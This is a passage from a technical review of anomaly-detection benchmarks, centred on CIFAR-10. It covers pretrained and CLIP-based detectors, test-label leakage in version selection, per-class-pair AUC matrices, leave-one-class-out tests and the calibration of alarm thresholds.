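This detector averaged 98.5 on CIFAR-10. Liznerski and colleagues also fine-tuned CLIP with normal images and outliers, which raised the average to 99.6. Their results on six datasets show how much depends on the images:

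| Dataset | Deep SVDD, normal images only | Ordinary classifier with outliers | CLIP with phrases only | CLIP fine-tuned with outliers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 64.8 | 96.1 | 98.5 | 99.6 |
| ImageNet, 30 classes | 61.1 | 97.7 | 99.9 | 99.9 |
| Bird species (CUB) | 59.0 | 84.1 | 97.1 | 97.5 |
| Textures (DTD) | 56.8 | 73.3 | 90.2 | 94.6 |
| Fashion-MNIST | 86.3 | 86.4 | 89.0 | 94.7 |
| MNIST | 97.6 | 98.4 | 59.0 | 96.0 |

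CLIP needs no normal images, but it needs the name of the normal class, which detectors aren't given under the usual protocol. A detector trained on 5,000 unlabelled dog photographs has to learn from them what is normal, whereas CLIP applies a concept it learned in pretraining. This approach would be hard to use for a camera feed whose normal content has no short description. The version of CLIP that relies on phrases alone can also barely detect anomalies among handwritten digits, which are easy for Deep SVDD.

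### Whether the unseen classes are really unseen

When dogs are the normal class, trucks and frogs are meant to be new to the detector. They are absent from its own training set, but not from the training data of the pretrained network it is built on. ImageNet contains labelled photographs of trucks, ships and frogs, so a network trained on it has learned features that separate them from dogs. CLIP's training data almost certainly includes captioned pictures of all ten CIFAR-10 classes.

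Liznerski and colleagues acknowledge the problem and warn that such scores may not carry over to other data. For the same reason, they report no ImageNet results for detectors whose networks were trained on ImageNet. In CLIP's defence, they cite a check by its developers, which found that overlap between its training data and common test sets made little difference on average. That check eases the concern about copied test images, but it does much less to address overlap in classes, because removing every copy of a CIFAR-10 truck image would still leave many other trucks in CLIP's training data.

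A convincing test of whether a pretrained network can detect something wholly new would use anomalies of a kind that did not exist, or that nobody had photographed, when the network was trained. CIFAR-10 contains no such anomalies. Its AUCs measure how well the network separates familiar kinds of object when images or words specify which kind is normal, which is a useful but different ability.

### Whether CIFAR-10 is saturated

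CIFAR-10 is close to saturated for detectors with pretrained networks. When dogs are the normal class, a single dog photograph that scores above all 9,000 anomalies puts 9,000 of the nine million pairs in the wrong order, which lowers the AUC by 0.1 points. The gap between the 99.3 of 2025 and the 99.6 of 2022 is therefore equivalent to three such photographs per class. A few mislabelled or unrecognisable images could account for most of the remaining error.

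Detectors with similar scores near 100 on the benchmark can also differ more on a harder test. GeneralAD and the detector by Park and colleagues both score 99.3 with one normal class. With five normal classes, GeneralAD scores 93.9 and Park and colleagues' detector scores 97.8, while the nearest-neighbour detector drops from 97.7 to 92.1.

Detectors that learn from normal images alone still have plenty of room to improve on CIFAR-10, since even CSI scores more than five points below the ceiling. Whether CIFAR-10 remains useful as a benchmark therefore depends on the kind of detector being compared.

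### Choosing settings with the test labels

Test labels can raise a score even if the training set contains no anomalies. Researchers might train their new detector on dogs, compute the test AUC after every few rounds of training, and publish the highest, which would make the detector look better than it is. Golan and El-Yaniv similarly tuned the one-class support vector machine in hindsight, but this helped a competing method and so made their own detector's lead look smaller than it was.

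The increase comes partly from luck and partly from real differences between versions. Suppose ten saved versions of a detector all have a true AUC of 86, and the sampling error for a CIFAR-10 class is about 0.46 points. If the errors were independent, the best of the ten measured AUCs would exceed the true value by about 0.7 points on average. The real excess would be smaller, since all ten versions are tested on the same photographs. Test labels also help to find the versions that really are better, but an operator without labelled anomalies couldn't make the same choice.

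Lu and Yan (2026), in *What Remains Without Leaking Test Labels?*, measured the total effect of test-label leakage on detectors that look for unusual graphs, such as molecules represented as atoms and bonds, rather than unusual images. The benchmark, UB-GOLD, is also built from classification datasets, and its detectors train only on normal graphs. But its shared code keeps the version of each detector with the highest test AUC, a rule the benchmark's own paper doesn't describe.

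Lu and Yan trained each detector once and compared ways of choosing which saved version to report. Across twelve detectors and nine datasets, choosing the version with the highest test AUC raised the reported AUC by an average of 5.12 points over taking the final version (95 percent confidence interval 3.97 to 6.24). To separate luck from real differences, they also chose the version on one half of the labelled test graphs and measured its AUC on the other half, and about half of the gain disappeared.

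The practice is common in that field. Lu and Yan examined 14 further code bases and found that eight used test labels to choose a version of the detector or its settings. The two best detectors kept their lead under every rule for choosing a version, but the order below them changed.

The 5-point figure can't be assumed to hold for CIFAR-10, because several of the graph datasets contain only a few hundred graphs, so luck plays a much larger part than it does with 10,000 test images. The gain from finding a truly better version might be just as large for images, particularly for detectors that get worse when trained too long. Papers don't always give enough detail to tell how the reported version was chosen. *Removing Geometric Bias in One-Class Anomaly Detection with Adaptive Feature Perturbation* (2025), for instance, follows the usual CIFAR-10 protocol and states that it will "report the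 best AUCs". The phrase could refer to the best of several settings, runs or stages of training, and doesn't in itself show that anyone used test labels to choose.

Liznerski and colleagues openly used test labels to select the image in their single-outlier experiment. They report an average AUC of 79.3 on ten ImageNet classes with one outlier image, which they found by searching for the highest test AUC. When they searched for the worst image instead, the ordinary classifier's AUC fell to 26.3. The experiment shows how informative a single image can be, but someone without test labels would not know which image to pick.

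### When anomalies from the test source reach the detector

Keeping the test images themselves out of the fitting does not always solve the problem. Lee and Kang (2026), in *Dataset identity, not novelty*, studied detectors that add a score to an image classifier with many known classes. They fitted each score on known images and one half of a collection of anomalies, then tested it on the other half. No image appeared on both sides. For comparison, they fitted the same score on other collections and tested it on one it had never seen. These are the average AUCs with CIFAR-100 as the known data:

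| What the researchers fitted | Anomaly collection partly seen | Anomaly collection wholly unseen |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 80.8 | 80.8 |
| One constant | 82.3 | 80.8 |
| Weights for 13 summary measurements | 85.2 | 80.4 |
| A linear score on all image features | 94.5 | 74.7 |

The linear score seems to improve detection by almost 14 points, but on an unfamiliar collection it does 6 points worse than a score with no fitting, because it had mostly learned to tell collections apart. Lee and Kang found no such inflation when they tuned a single constant on a separate validation dataset, so a little tuning on outside anomalies can be harmless.

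This matters for outlier exposure too, because a whole network trained with outliers has far more freedom than a linear score. In a one-versus-rest test, the normal images and the anomalies come from the same dataset, so recognising the dataset wouldn't separate them. The detector can still specialise in the kinds of image its outliers contained, and a benchmark whose anomalies resemble those outliers will not reveal this specialisation.

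### Leaderboards and the case for outside data

*Critical Review for One-class Classification* (Hayashi, Cimr and colleagues, 2024) examined the CIFAR-10 leaderboard on Papers with Code as of 19 April 2024. The top nine entries all used pretrained networks, and two of them also used outlier images. The best detector trained on one class alone was CSI, in tenth place. Of the 24 entries in the paper's table, 14 broke the one-class rule, including one trained on labelled anomalies.

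Some of the averages behind such a ranking look different once the extra information stands next to them:

| Detector | Information besides normal training images | CIFAR-10 average |
|---|---|---|
| CSI | None | 94.3 |
| Ordinary classifier (Liznerski and colleagues) | Outlier images | 96.1 |
| PANDA | Pretrained network | 96.2 |
| CLIP with phrases only | Pretrained network and class name, but no normal images | 98.5 |
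| PANDA with outliers | Pretrained network and outlier images | 98.9 |
| Teacher and students (Park and colleagues) | Pretrained network | 99.3 |
| CLIP fine-tuned | Pretrained network, class name and outlier images | 99.6 |

Hayashi and colleagues want one-class comparisons to exclude detectors that use outside data. Under their rule, a detector may not use real images of other classes in any form, but it may use artificial ones. The rule therefore allows CSI's rotated dogs, and it would also allow a network pretrained entirely on computer-generated patterns. The rule makes sense if the question is how much a detector can learn from normal images alone. Without it, a researcher with a better way of learning from one class has to compete with networks already trained on thousands of others.

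They also concede that the objection does not matter in applications, where the aim is to catch anomalies. Anyone building an image detector can download a pretrained network or a collection of web photographs, and it would be odd to refuse that help just to follow a rule. For everyday photographs, a test that forbids such help measures performance under a restriction that no user has to accept.

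The argument is weaker for unusual images. Liznerski and colleagues list cases in which a pretrained network may not be an option, such as very subtle novelties, hardware that needs a smaller network, or security concerns about using a publicly known network. Access to outside data also doesn't guarantee a good result. Two of the pretrained entries on the leaderboard scored only 86.5 and 83.7. Hayashi and colleagues suggest that further training on one class may have erased what the networks had learned about the others.

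Test labels are different because the anomalies a deployed detector receives are unlabelled. An operator may have a few labelled examples from past incidents to tune the detector with, but a fair benchmark would then have to provide such examples separately from the anomalies used for the final score.

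## How the choice of classes shapes the score

A detector's score depends on which classes are in the dataset. CIFAR-10 includes classes that look alike, such as cats and dogs, and classes that look very different, such as frogs and trucks. A one-versus-rest AUC averages over easy and hard comparisons, so it can be high even when the detector barely separates one of the anomalous classes from the normal class.

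### The AUC as an average over anomaly classes

Take a task with n normal test images and m anomalies, of which m_j belong to class j. The AUC is a share of anomaly-normal pairs, and every pair contains exactly one anomaly, so the pairs fall into groups by the class of that anomaly. Group j has m_j n pairs, and the share of them in the right order is AUC_j, the AUC against class j alone. Therefore

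$$\mathrm{AUC} = \frac{1}{mn}\sum_j m_j n\,\mathrm{AUC}_j = \sum_j \frac{m_j}{m}\,\mathrm{AUC}_j$$

When the C − 1 anomaly classes are the same size, each has weight 1/(C − 1), so the AUC is the mean of the per-class AUCs. This holds exactly for any such test set and any detector.

Suppose a detector trained on cats has an AUC of 1.00 against eight classes and 0.55 against dogs. Its AUC for the whole task is (8 × 1.00 + 0.55)/9 = 0.95. A detector with 0.95 against each of the nine classes has the same overall AUC, but it is much better at telling dogs from cats.

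The more classes a dataset has, the less a detector's AUC falls when it fails on one of them. If a detector separates every anomaly class perfectly except one, which it ranks at random, its AUC is 0.944 on a CIFAR-10 task, 0.974 on a task with the 20 CIFAR-100 superclasses and 0.983 on the 30-class ImageNet benchmark. On CatsVsDogs, which has only one anomaly class, it is 0.5.

The AUC has the advantage of not depending on how common anomalies are overall, but it still varies with the mix of anomalies, which in these benchmarks comes from the dataset's class sizes.

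The published benchmark figure also averages over the normal classes. For CIFAR-10, it gives equal weight to all 10 × 9 = 90 ordered pairs of classes, whether or not anyone needs to tell the two classes in a pair apart.

### Ninety pairs of classes

Xiao, Yan and Amit (2021), in *Do We Really Need to Learn Representations from In-domain Data*, published AUCs for all ninety pairs. Their detector uses a network pretrained on ImageNet without labels, which turns an image x into a vector z. It sorts the vectors of the normal training images into four clusters with centres μ₁, …, μ₄ and scores a test image by its distance to the nearest centre:

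$$s(x) = \min_m\,(z-\mu_m)^{\top}\Sigma^{-1}(z-\mu_m)$$

Σ is the covariance matrix of the normal vectors around their centres. It makes a deviation count for less in directions where normal images vary a lot. The detector's CIFAR-10 average is 93.8, and these are the AUCs behind it, with the normal class on the left, the anomaly class on top, and vehicles listed before animals:

| | Plane | Car | Ship | Truck | Bird | Cat | Deer | Dog | Frog | Horse | Mean |
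|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plane | – | 94.5 | 81.1 | 91.4 | 95.7 | 98.9 | 97.4 | 99.3 | 99.1 | 96.8 | 95.0 |
| Car | 97.2 | – | 96.0 | 76.5 | 99.8 | 99.7 | 99.6 | 99.8 | 99.8 | 99.6 | 96.5 |
| Ship | 86.2 | 92.5 | – | 90.0 | 99.2 | 99.4 | 98.9 | 99.6 | 99.7 | 99.0 | 96.0 |
| Truck | 96.4 | 79.5 | 96.5 | – | 99.9 | 99.8 | 99.9 | 99.9 | 99.9 | 99.3 | 96.9 |
| Bird | 87.8 | 99.5 | 98.0 | 99.2 | – | 90.5 | 63.5 | 90.5 | 87.0 | 79.7 | 88.4 |
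| Cat | 95.4 | 98.5 | 98.1 | 97.9 | 91.1 | – | 81.7 | 58.4 | 82.9 | 83.1 | 87.4 |
| Deer | 96.6 | 99.7 | 98.9 | 99.3 | 90.2 | 93.8 | – | 93.5 | 92.3 | 69.2 | 92.6 |
| Dog | 99.3 | 99.7 | 99.7 | 99.6 | 97.5 | 81.9 | 90.4 | – | 96.1 | 85.3 | 94.3 |
| Frog | 98.7 | 99.7 | 99.7 | 99.8 | 94.5 | 93.3 | 89.0 | 95.8 | – | 97.6 | 96.4 |
| Horse | 96.9 | 99.2 | 99.2 | 98.2 | 96.4 | 95.1 | 75.7 | 91.9 | 98.3 | – | 94.5 |

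The row means are within 0.2 points of the one-versus-rest AUCs that Xiao and colleagues report separately. The differences probably arise because they test on a random sample of anomalies, equal in number to the normal images, so the nine classes aren't represented exactly equally.

Of the ninety AUCs, 58 are above 95 and seven are below 80. The lowest is 58.4, for dogs as anomalies among cats, which is close to the 50 expected from guessing. Yet the full cat task has an AUC of 87.4. If half of the anomalies were dogs and the rest came equally from the other eight classes, the same detector would have an AUC of 74.7.

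Pairs that compare a vehicle with an animal raise the average AUC to 93.8. These 48 of the 90 pairs average 98.7, while the other 42, which compare two vehicles or two animals, average 88.2. Each detector trains on only one class, so classes can be dropped from the test without retraining, and the new average can be calculated from the existing matrix. With only the six animal classes, the average would be 87.5.

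The AUC for a pair of classes depends on which one is normal as well as on how alike they look, so the matrix is also asymmetric. With birds as the normal class, the AUC against deer is 63.5, but with deer as the normal class, the AUC against birds is 90.2. A likely reason is that photographs of birds vary more. If their vectors spread over a wide region, many deer can fall inside it, while most birds fall outside the narrower region that deer occupy.

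Better detectors can have the same weakness. The detector in *Positive Difference Distribution for Image Outlier Detection using Normalizing Flows* (2022), which trains with ImageNet photographs as contrast, separates trucks and cars almost perfectly from the other classes, but its AUC for separating them from each other is about 90. If its other eight AUCs were 100, the task would average 98.9.

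### The spread between normal classes

Averaging over normal classes also hides differences between them. The rotation-and-translation detector of Hendrycks and colleagues has an average AUC of 90.1, but its scores range from 77.5 for airplanes to 96.9 for automobiles. Airplanes may be harder partly because a plane against an empty sky gives few clues about which way up the photograph is. The version that recognised only rotations scored even lower on airplanes, at 71.9.

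The 77.5 looks even weaker given that an untrained network with random weights scores 77.4 on airplanes in a table by Xiao and colleagues. The airplane score is presumably high because sky and open backgrounds are easy to tell apart from fur and streets. The same network averages only 57.5 over the ten classes. The chance level of 50 is therefore a fair baseline for only some normal classes.

Detectors with almost the same average can do well on different classes. SSD, which measures distances between vectors that a network learned from the normal images, averages 90.0. Its AUC is 5.2 points higher than the rotation-and-translation detector's on airplanes and 7.9 points lower on deer. CSI averages 94.3 and the detector by Xiao and colleagues averages 93.8, but each scores higher on five of the ten classes. CSI is 4.9 points lower on airplanes and 4.4 points higher on horses. For monitoring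 one kind of object, the AUC on the most similar normal class is a better guide than the average.

### Ahmed and Courville's objection

Ahmed and Courville discourage the one-versus-rest design altogether and name the paper by Golan and El-Yaniv as an example of it. They object that the design takes a dataset built for recognising many kinds of object and trains on only one. Their more serious objection is that its anomalies are different objects, such as a frog among trucks, whereas in practice people who train on one class are usually looking for subtle variations of the same object, such as a damaged part among intact ones.

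They recommend leave-one-class-out tests on CIFAR-10 and STL-10 as the default benchmark. In these tests, confusion between similar classes affects more of the score. When trucks are the normal class in a one-versus-rest test, automobiles make up one ninth of the anomalies, so confusing the two affects only one ninth of the pairs of normal and anomalous images. When automobiles are the held-out class, the normal data include trucks. An automobile mistaken for a truck gets a low anomaly score and ranks below unusual normal images of every class, so the confusion affects all the pairs. With the simple confidence score, average precision was 14.1 for held-out automobiles and 49.1 for held-out deer, compared with 10 for random scoring.

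For finer distinctions, they built five subsets of ImageNet in which all classes are close relatives. The spider subset, for example, includes tarantulas, black widows and wolf spiders. They held out one class at a time, trained a classifier on the others and used its confidence to flag the missing class. Each class has about 1,300 training images and 50 test images. The average precision was as follows:

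| Subset | Classes | Random scoring | Confidence score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hounds | 12 | 8.3 | 23.9 |
| Cars | 10 | 10.0 | 21.5 |
| Colubrid snakes | 9 | 11.1 | 18.6 |
| Spiders | 6 | 16.7 | 21.2 |
| Fungi | 6 | 16.7 | 42.6 |

On CIFAR-10, the same method had an average precision of 34.9, three and a half times the level of random scoring. On spiders, it was about a quarter above random scoring. The close relationship between the spider classes may explain the gap, but so may the much smaller training sets and weaker classifiers. The classifiers' accuracy on known spider species was 68 percent, compared with 96 percent on known CIFAR-10 classes. Fungi are easier than spiders both to classify and to flag as anomalies. None of these detectors learned from a single class, so the results show that fine distinctions are hard but don't measure how hard they are for a one-class detector.

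One defence of one-versus-rest tests is that all the images come from the same dataset, so a detector can't succeed by recognising where a picture came from. Ahmed and Courville's own evidence supports this. They fitted a very crude model of pixel colours, a mixture of three bell curves per colour channel, to CIFAR-10. Its average precision was 97 to 99.8 on four of five common cross-dataset tests. On leave-one-class-out tests, where the anomalies also come from CIFAR-10, its average precision was only 11.2, barely above random scoring.

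Faulty image processing can give a detector a shortcut for telling anomalies from normal images. An older set of shrunken scene photographs, a popular source of anomalies for CIFAR-10, contains artificial noise from a flawed resizing step. Xiao and colleagues' AUC fell from 98.5 on this set to 92.9 on a corrected version, and the rotation-and-translation detector's fell from 89.2 to 81.6. In a one-versus-rest test, normal images and anomalies have gone through the same processing, so a detector can't use processing differences to separate them.

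Another defense of using anomalies from the same dataset is that they are difficult to detect. Hendrycks and colleagues describe them as a hard challenge because they are close to the normal data. Xiao and colleagues agree, because the detector has less training data and the anomalies share the texture of the normal images. In their own results, anomalies from the same dataset were harder to detect than house numbers but easier than images from CIFAR-100, a different dataset with similar photographs. Their detector's average one-versus-rest AUC was 93.8. With all of CIFAR-10 as normal, its AUC was 98.3 on house numbers and 81.7 on CIFAR-100.

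A shared dataset doesn't remove every shortcut either. Ahmed and Courville point out that photos of ringneck snakes usually show them in someone's hand, because the snakes are small, and that photos of race cars usually show a race track. A detector could flag the hand or the track rather than the animal or the car. Partly for this reason, they recommend holding out each class in turn, so that no single coincidence determines the result.

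On balance, the replies are a good reason to prefer one-versus-rest tests to crude cross-dataset ones. But they don't answer the objection about subtle variants, and they don't show whether the leading CIFAR-10 detectors also lead on finer anomalies.

### Normal data with several kinds of object

Another criticism of the design is that it makes the normal data too uniform. *Sub-clusters of Normal Data for Anomaly Detection* (2020) argues that a single normal class may make the task too easy and too unrealistic, and proposes tests with several normal classes.

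Park, Moon and colleagues (2021) explain in *What Is Wrong with One-Class Anomaly Detection?* why variety among normal images could hurt detection. A driver's normal view, for example, includes many kinds of road sign. A detector that draws one boundary around all normal images has to make it wide, so anomalies that fall between the kinds can end up inside it. Deep SVDD seems likely to fail this way because it pulls every normal image towards a single centre. Park and colleagues instead group the normal images into clusters, train a classifier with the clusters as classes, and flag images on which its confidence is low.

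For one of their tests, they grouped CIFAR-10 into four vehicles and six animals. Deep SVDD had an AUC of 52.7 with all the animals as normal, compared with an average of 61.9 when each animal was the only normal class. This drop probably understates the effect of grouping, because the anomalies in the grouped test are all vehicles, and the matrix by Xiao and colleagues suggests that vehicles are the easiest anomalies for an animal detector. The clustering method scored 72.8 on the grouped test. Its lead over Deep SVDD is 20 points there, but only about two points on ordinary one-versus-rest tests.

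Grouping the classes also changes which look-alikes end up on opposite sides. *A Unified Model for Multi-class Anomaly Detection* (2022) splits CIFAR-10 into five normal and five anomalous classes in four ways. The paper compares its own detector, UniAD, with PANDA and other methods:

| Normal classes | PANDA | UniAD |
|---|---|---|
| Airplane, automobile, bird, cat, deer | 66.6 | 84.4 |
| Dog, frog, horse, ship, truck | 73.2 | 80.9 |
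| Airplane, bird, deer, frog, ship | 77.1 | 93.0 |
| Automobile, cat, dog, horse, truck | 72.9 | 90.6 |

UniAD does about nine points better on the last two splits than on the first two, although all four use the same ten classes. Similar-looking classes may explain the gap. The first two splits separate cats from dogs, automobiles from trucks, airplanes from ships and deer from horses. Of these pairs, the last two splits separate only deer from horses. PANDA shows the same tendency less clearly. Its average over the four splits is 72.4, compared with 96.2 in one-versus-rest tests.

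### Anomalies inside the normal data

When there are many normal classes, a held-out class can look more typical than the normal images. *Testing the Test* (Ascárate, Lebrat and colleagues, 2026) studies this problem in leave-one-class-out tests and proposes a way to check, before any training, whether the held-out class is unusual in the space where the detector measures distance.

Their measure is called neighbourhood class leakage. It starts from a labelled set of m images and a fixed way of turning each one into a list of numbers. For image i with class y_i, find its k nearest neighbours N_k(i) and compute the share that belong to other classes. Then average over all images:

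$$L_k = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m}\frac{1}{k}\sum_{j\in N_k(i)}\mathbf{1}[y_j\neq y_i]$$

Leakage is 0 when every image's neighbours all belong to its own class. It would be about 0.9 if neighbours were picked at random from ten classes of equal size.

Ascárate and colleagues measured leakage on Fashion-MNIST, CIFAR-10 and Imagenette, a ten-class subset of ImageNet. They ran three standard detectors on both the raw pixels and the codes of a variational autoencoder trained on unlabelled normal images. The first detector uses the distance to the nearest normal images. The second, Isolation Forest, checks how quickly random cuts through the data isolate a point. The third, Local Outlier Factor, compares the density of the data around a point with the density around its neighbours. The researchers kept the settings the same for all held-out classes.

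They summarised the ten AUCs with several rates. The inversion rate is the share of held-out classes with an AUC below 0.5. The near-chance rate is the share within 0.05 of 0.5. Direction instability measures whether the classes agree on which end of the score is the anomalous one. If n₊ of the K classes have an AUC clearly above 0.5 and n₋ clearly below, it is

$$\rho_{\mathrm{dir}} = 1 - \frac{\max(n_+,\,n_-)}{K}$$

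These are the results, averaged over the three detectors:

| Dataset | Images described by | Leakage | Inversion rate | Near-chance rate | Direction instability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fashion-MNIST | Pixels | 0.24 | 0.03 | 0.07 | 0.10 |
| Fashion-MNIST | Autoencoder codes | 0.23 | 0.23 | 0.23 | 0.30 |
| CIFAR-10 | Pixels | 0.76 | 0.43 | 0.13 | 0.50 |
| CIFAR-10 | Autoencoder codes | 0.79 | 0.50 | 0.03 | 0.50 |
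| Imagenette | Pixels | 0.78 | 0.43 | 0.43 | 0.63 |
| Imagenette | Autoencoder codes | 0.84 | 0.50 | 0.33 | 0.63 |

On CIFAR-10 pixels, the held-out class looked more normal than the normal images in 13 of the 30 combinations of held-out class and detector, an inversion rate of 0.43. A rate of 0.03 corresponds to one of 30. Only 13 percent of the CIFAR-10 pixel AUCs were close to chance, so most of the inversions there were not borderline.

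Reversing the score does not fix this either, because the right direction changes with the held-out class. Ascárate and colleagues argue that even a detector that ranks the images better, and so reaches a higher AUC, might do so by exploiting quirks of a particular dataset and split, without learning what is unusual in general. They conclude that such benchmarks measure how classes overlap in a particular space, and that papers should report leakage and direction instability alongside the AUC.

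The evidence for inversion with simple detectors is solid, but the argument about better detectors is weaker because it describes something that could happen, and the experiments don't show it happening with any strong detector. Raw pixels and autoencoder codes are poor at grouping photographs by what they show. Deecke and colleagues, who start from a network pretrained on ImageNet, averaged 94.7 on the same kind of CIFAR-10 test, so at least one representation can largely separate the held-out classes from the normal ones. The problem seems to come from the combination of benchmark and representation more than from the benchmark itself.

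Leakage is also a rather coarse warning sign. The six values form two clusters, one near 0.24 and one near 0.8, so the experiment mostly compares low leakage with high leakage. The order within the lower cluster is wrong, since the autoencoder codes of Fashion-MNIST have slightly less leakage than its pixels but a higher inversion rate (0.23 versus 0.03). Because leakage is a single number for a whole dataset, it also can't show which classes will cause problems.

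This kind of overlap also occurs in real data. Ruff and colleagues note in their review that, in biomedical data, healthy people often differ from one another as much as they differ from patients. A test with high leakage may therefore imitate some real problems fairly well, even if its AUCs are hard to interpret.

### Inversion in one-versus-rest tests

Only part of Ascárate and colleagues' argument applies to one-versus-rest tests, which they didn't run. The leakage value is the same in leave-one-class-out and one-versus-rest tests (0.76 for CIFAR-10 pixels), because the formula doesn't use the division into normal and anomalous classes. Their inversion rates, however, don't apply to one-versus-rest tests. In a leave-one-class-out test, the nine normal classes fill much of the space, and the tenth can easily fall among them. In a one-versus-rest test, the normal images fill less of the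 space, and an inverted AUC requires the other nine classes, on average, to look more normal than the normal class does.

Weak detectors still score below chance, an AUC of 50, on some classes. In the experiments by Hendrycks and colleagues, a one-class SVM trained on raw pixels has an AUC of 40.9 for automobiles. Its 48.5 for trucks is within two standard errors of chance. In the table by Xiao and colleagues, a variational autoencoder scores 38.6 on both automobiles and trucks. PixelCNN, a network that estimates the probability of an image pixel by pixel, scores 34.0 on ships and 99.5 on automobiles.

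Inversions have a different meaning in one-versus-rest tests. Any two leave-one-class-out tests on CIFAR-10 share eight of their nine normal classes, so if the ranking reverses between them, the change is mostly due to the new anomaly. Two one-versus-rest tests share no normal images, so if the autoencoder ranks anomalies correctly when deer are the normal class and backwards when trucks are, the cause may be the normal class. An operator who monitors only trucks could then, in principle, reverse the score after seeing a few labelled anomalies.

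Direction instability corresponds more closely to disagreement within one row of the class-by-class matrix, where the detector stays the same and only the anomaly class changes. The AUC for a whole task doesn't show this disagreement. The AUC of 40.9 for automobiles means that at least one of the nine anomaly classes has an AUC of 40.9 or less, but others could be well above 50, and reversing the score would lower their AUCs.

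Stronger detectors rarely show inversion on whole tasks. In the table by Xiao and colleagues, only the untrained network, the variational autoencoder, PixelCNN and the one-class SVM have AUCs below 50%. In the matrix for their own detector, no pair of classes falls below 58.4%. Without such a matrix, a good average doesn't rule out inversion on a single pair, because a detector that separates the normal class perfectly from eight others but has an AUC of 10% against the ninth still averages 90%.

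## From a ranking score to an alarm threshold

A detector that ranks images well can't raise an alarm until someone picks a threshold. A benchmark can report the AUC without one, but a deployed detector has to classify each image as it arrives. Its operator needs to know how many false alarms to expect and how many anomalies the detector will catch, and the AUC doesn't determine either number.

### Setting a threshold without anomalies

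An operator usually has plenty of normal images but no representative anomalies, so the threshold has to come from the normal scores. The standard method is to hold some normal images out of training, score them, and set the threshold at a high quantile of those scores. For a false positive rate of about 5 percent, this is the 95th percentile. A threshold based on the training images would probably be too low, because a detector tends to give them lower scores than new normal images.

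The quantile gives only an estimate, since another set of held-out images would lead to another threshold. Deng (2026), in *Distribution-free false-alarm calibration and chance-corrected spatial evaluation for industrial anomaly detection*, adds a guarantee based on an old statistical result. Sort the m held-out scores from lowest to highest and use the r-th as the threshold, where r is the lowest rank that satisfies

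$$P(Z \ge m-r+1) \ge 1-\delta, \qquad Z \sim \mathrm{Binomial}(m,\alpha)$$

Z is the number of held-out images that fall in the top share α of all normal scores. If Z is at least m − r + 1, the r-th score lies in that top share, so at most a share α of future normal images can score above it. The true FPR is therefore at most α with confidence 1 − δ, whatever the shape of the score distribution.

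A low target FPR requires many held-out normal images. The highest threshold available is the largest of the m held-out scores. One of the spacecraft detectors that Mittag and colleagues tested uses this rule. The true FPR exceeds the target α only if none of the m images falls in the top share α of normal scores, which has probability (1 − α)^m. To keep that probability below 5 percent, an operator needs 59 normal images for a target FPR of 5 percent, 299 for 1 percent and 2,995 for 0.1 percent. In a CIFAR-10 task, someone could hold out 500 of the 5,000 dog photographs and use the second-highest score as the threshold, which would support a claim that the FPR is at most 1 percent.

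Deng tried the method on factory images with 150 held-out normals and a target FPR of 10 percent, which sets the threshold at the 142nd lowest score. The average FPR on new normal images was between 4.8 and 6.8 percent, depending on the detector and the imaging method. This is close to the expected average of 9/151, or 6 percent. On a second dataset, of magnetic tiles, one of six runs had an FPR of 12.3 percent. This is consistent with the guarantee, which holds for only 95 percent of calibration samples.

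Another approach uses a classifier's mistakes as stand-ins for anomalies. In *Out of Distribution Detection for Efficient Continual Learning in Quality Prediction*, Hahn, Voets and colleagues (2025) monitor arc welding with a model that predicts from current and voltage whether a weld is good. They choose the threshold that maximises TPR − FPR for separating the model's wrong predictions from its correct ones. This method needs no examples of unfamiliar welds, but it assumes that unfamiliar inputs get scores like those of familiar inputs the model misjudges. It also gives the two rates equal weight, however rare anomalies are.

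### A worked example with two bell curves

Suppose that normal scores follow a Gaussian distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and that anomaly scores follow one with mean d and the same standard deviation. Real scores rarely look like this, but the assumption makes the arithmetic easy. With Φ for the cumulative distribution function of the standard Gaussian,

$$\mathrm{AUC} = \Phi\!\left(\frac{d}{\sqrt{2}}\right), \qquad \mathrm{TPR} = \Phi\big(d - z_\alpha\big)$$

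where z_α is the threshold that a share α of normal scores exceed. An AUC of 0.95 requires d = 2.33. The threshold for an FPR of 5 percent is 1.64, which gives a TPR of 75 percent. For an FPR of 1 percent, the threshold rises to 2.33. That is also the average anomaly score, so the detector catches only half of the anomalies.

Suppose that one input in 1,000 is an anomaly, so that 100,000 inputs include 100 anomalies and 99,900 normal images. At an FPR of 1 percent, the detector flags 50 anomalies and 999 normal images, or about twenty false alarms for every real anomaly. Its precision is therefore 50/1,049, or about 5 percent.

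The same detector with the same threshold has far higher precision on a CIFAR-10 task only because a larger share of the images are anomalies. It flags 4,500 of the 9,000 anomalies and 10 of the 1,000 normal images, for a precision of 99.8 percent.

A higher AUC helps less than one might hope:

| AUC | TPR at 5% FPR | TPR at 1% FPR | Precision at 1% FPR, one anomaly per 1,000 inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
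| 0.90 | 57% | 30% | 3% |
| 0.95 | 75% | 50% | 5% |
| 0.99 | 95% | 83% | 8% |

Precision stays low in the last column because every row has 999 false alarms and only 100 anomalies to find. Better precision requires a higher threshold. With an AUC of 0.99, the detector could have an FPR of 0.05 percent and still catch half of the anomalies, and about half of its flags would be correct.

A CIFAR-10 task can't measure an FPR that low. It has 1,000 normal test images, so the smallest nonzero FPR it can measure is 0.1 percent. In the example, that rate produces about 100 false alarms, as many as there are anomalies. The 30-class ImageNet benchmark has 100 normal images per task, so its smallest nonzero FPR is 1 percent.

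### How far the AUC and the alarm can diverge

The assumption that the two bell curves have equal spread strongly affects the TPR. With the AUC held at 0.95, the TPR at an FPR of 1 percent is 75 percent if the anomaly scores have a standard deviation of 2, but 16 percent if they have a standard deviation of 0.5.

Without any assumption about shape, the AUC restricts the alarm even less. Take a ROC curve that passes through an FPR of f and a TPR of t. To the left of that point the curve is at most t high, and to the right it is at least t high, so

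$$t(1-f) \;\le\; \mathrm{AUC} \;\le\; 1 - f(1-t)$$

With f = 0.01 and t = 0, the upper limit is 0.99, so a detector can have an AUC of 0.99 and catch no anomalies at an FPR of 1 percent. This happens if 1 percent of the normal images are strange enough to score above every anomaly and the rest score below every anomaly.

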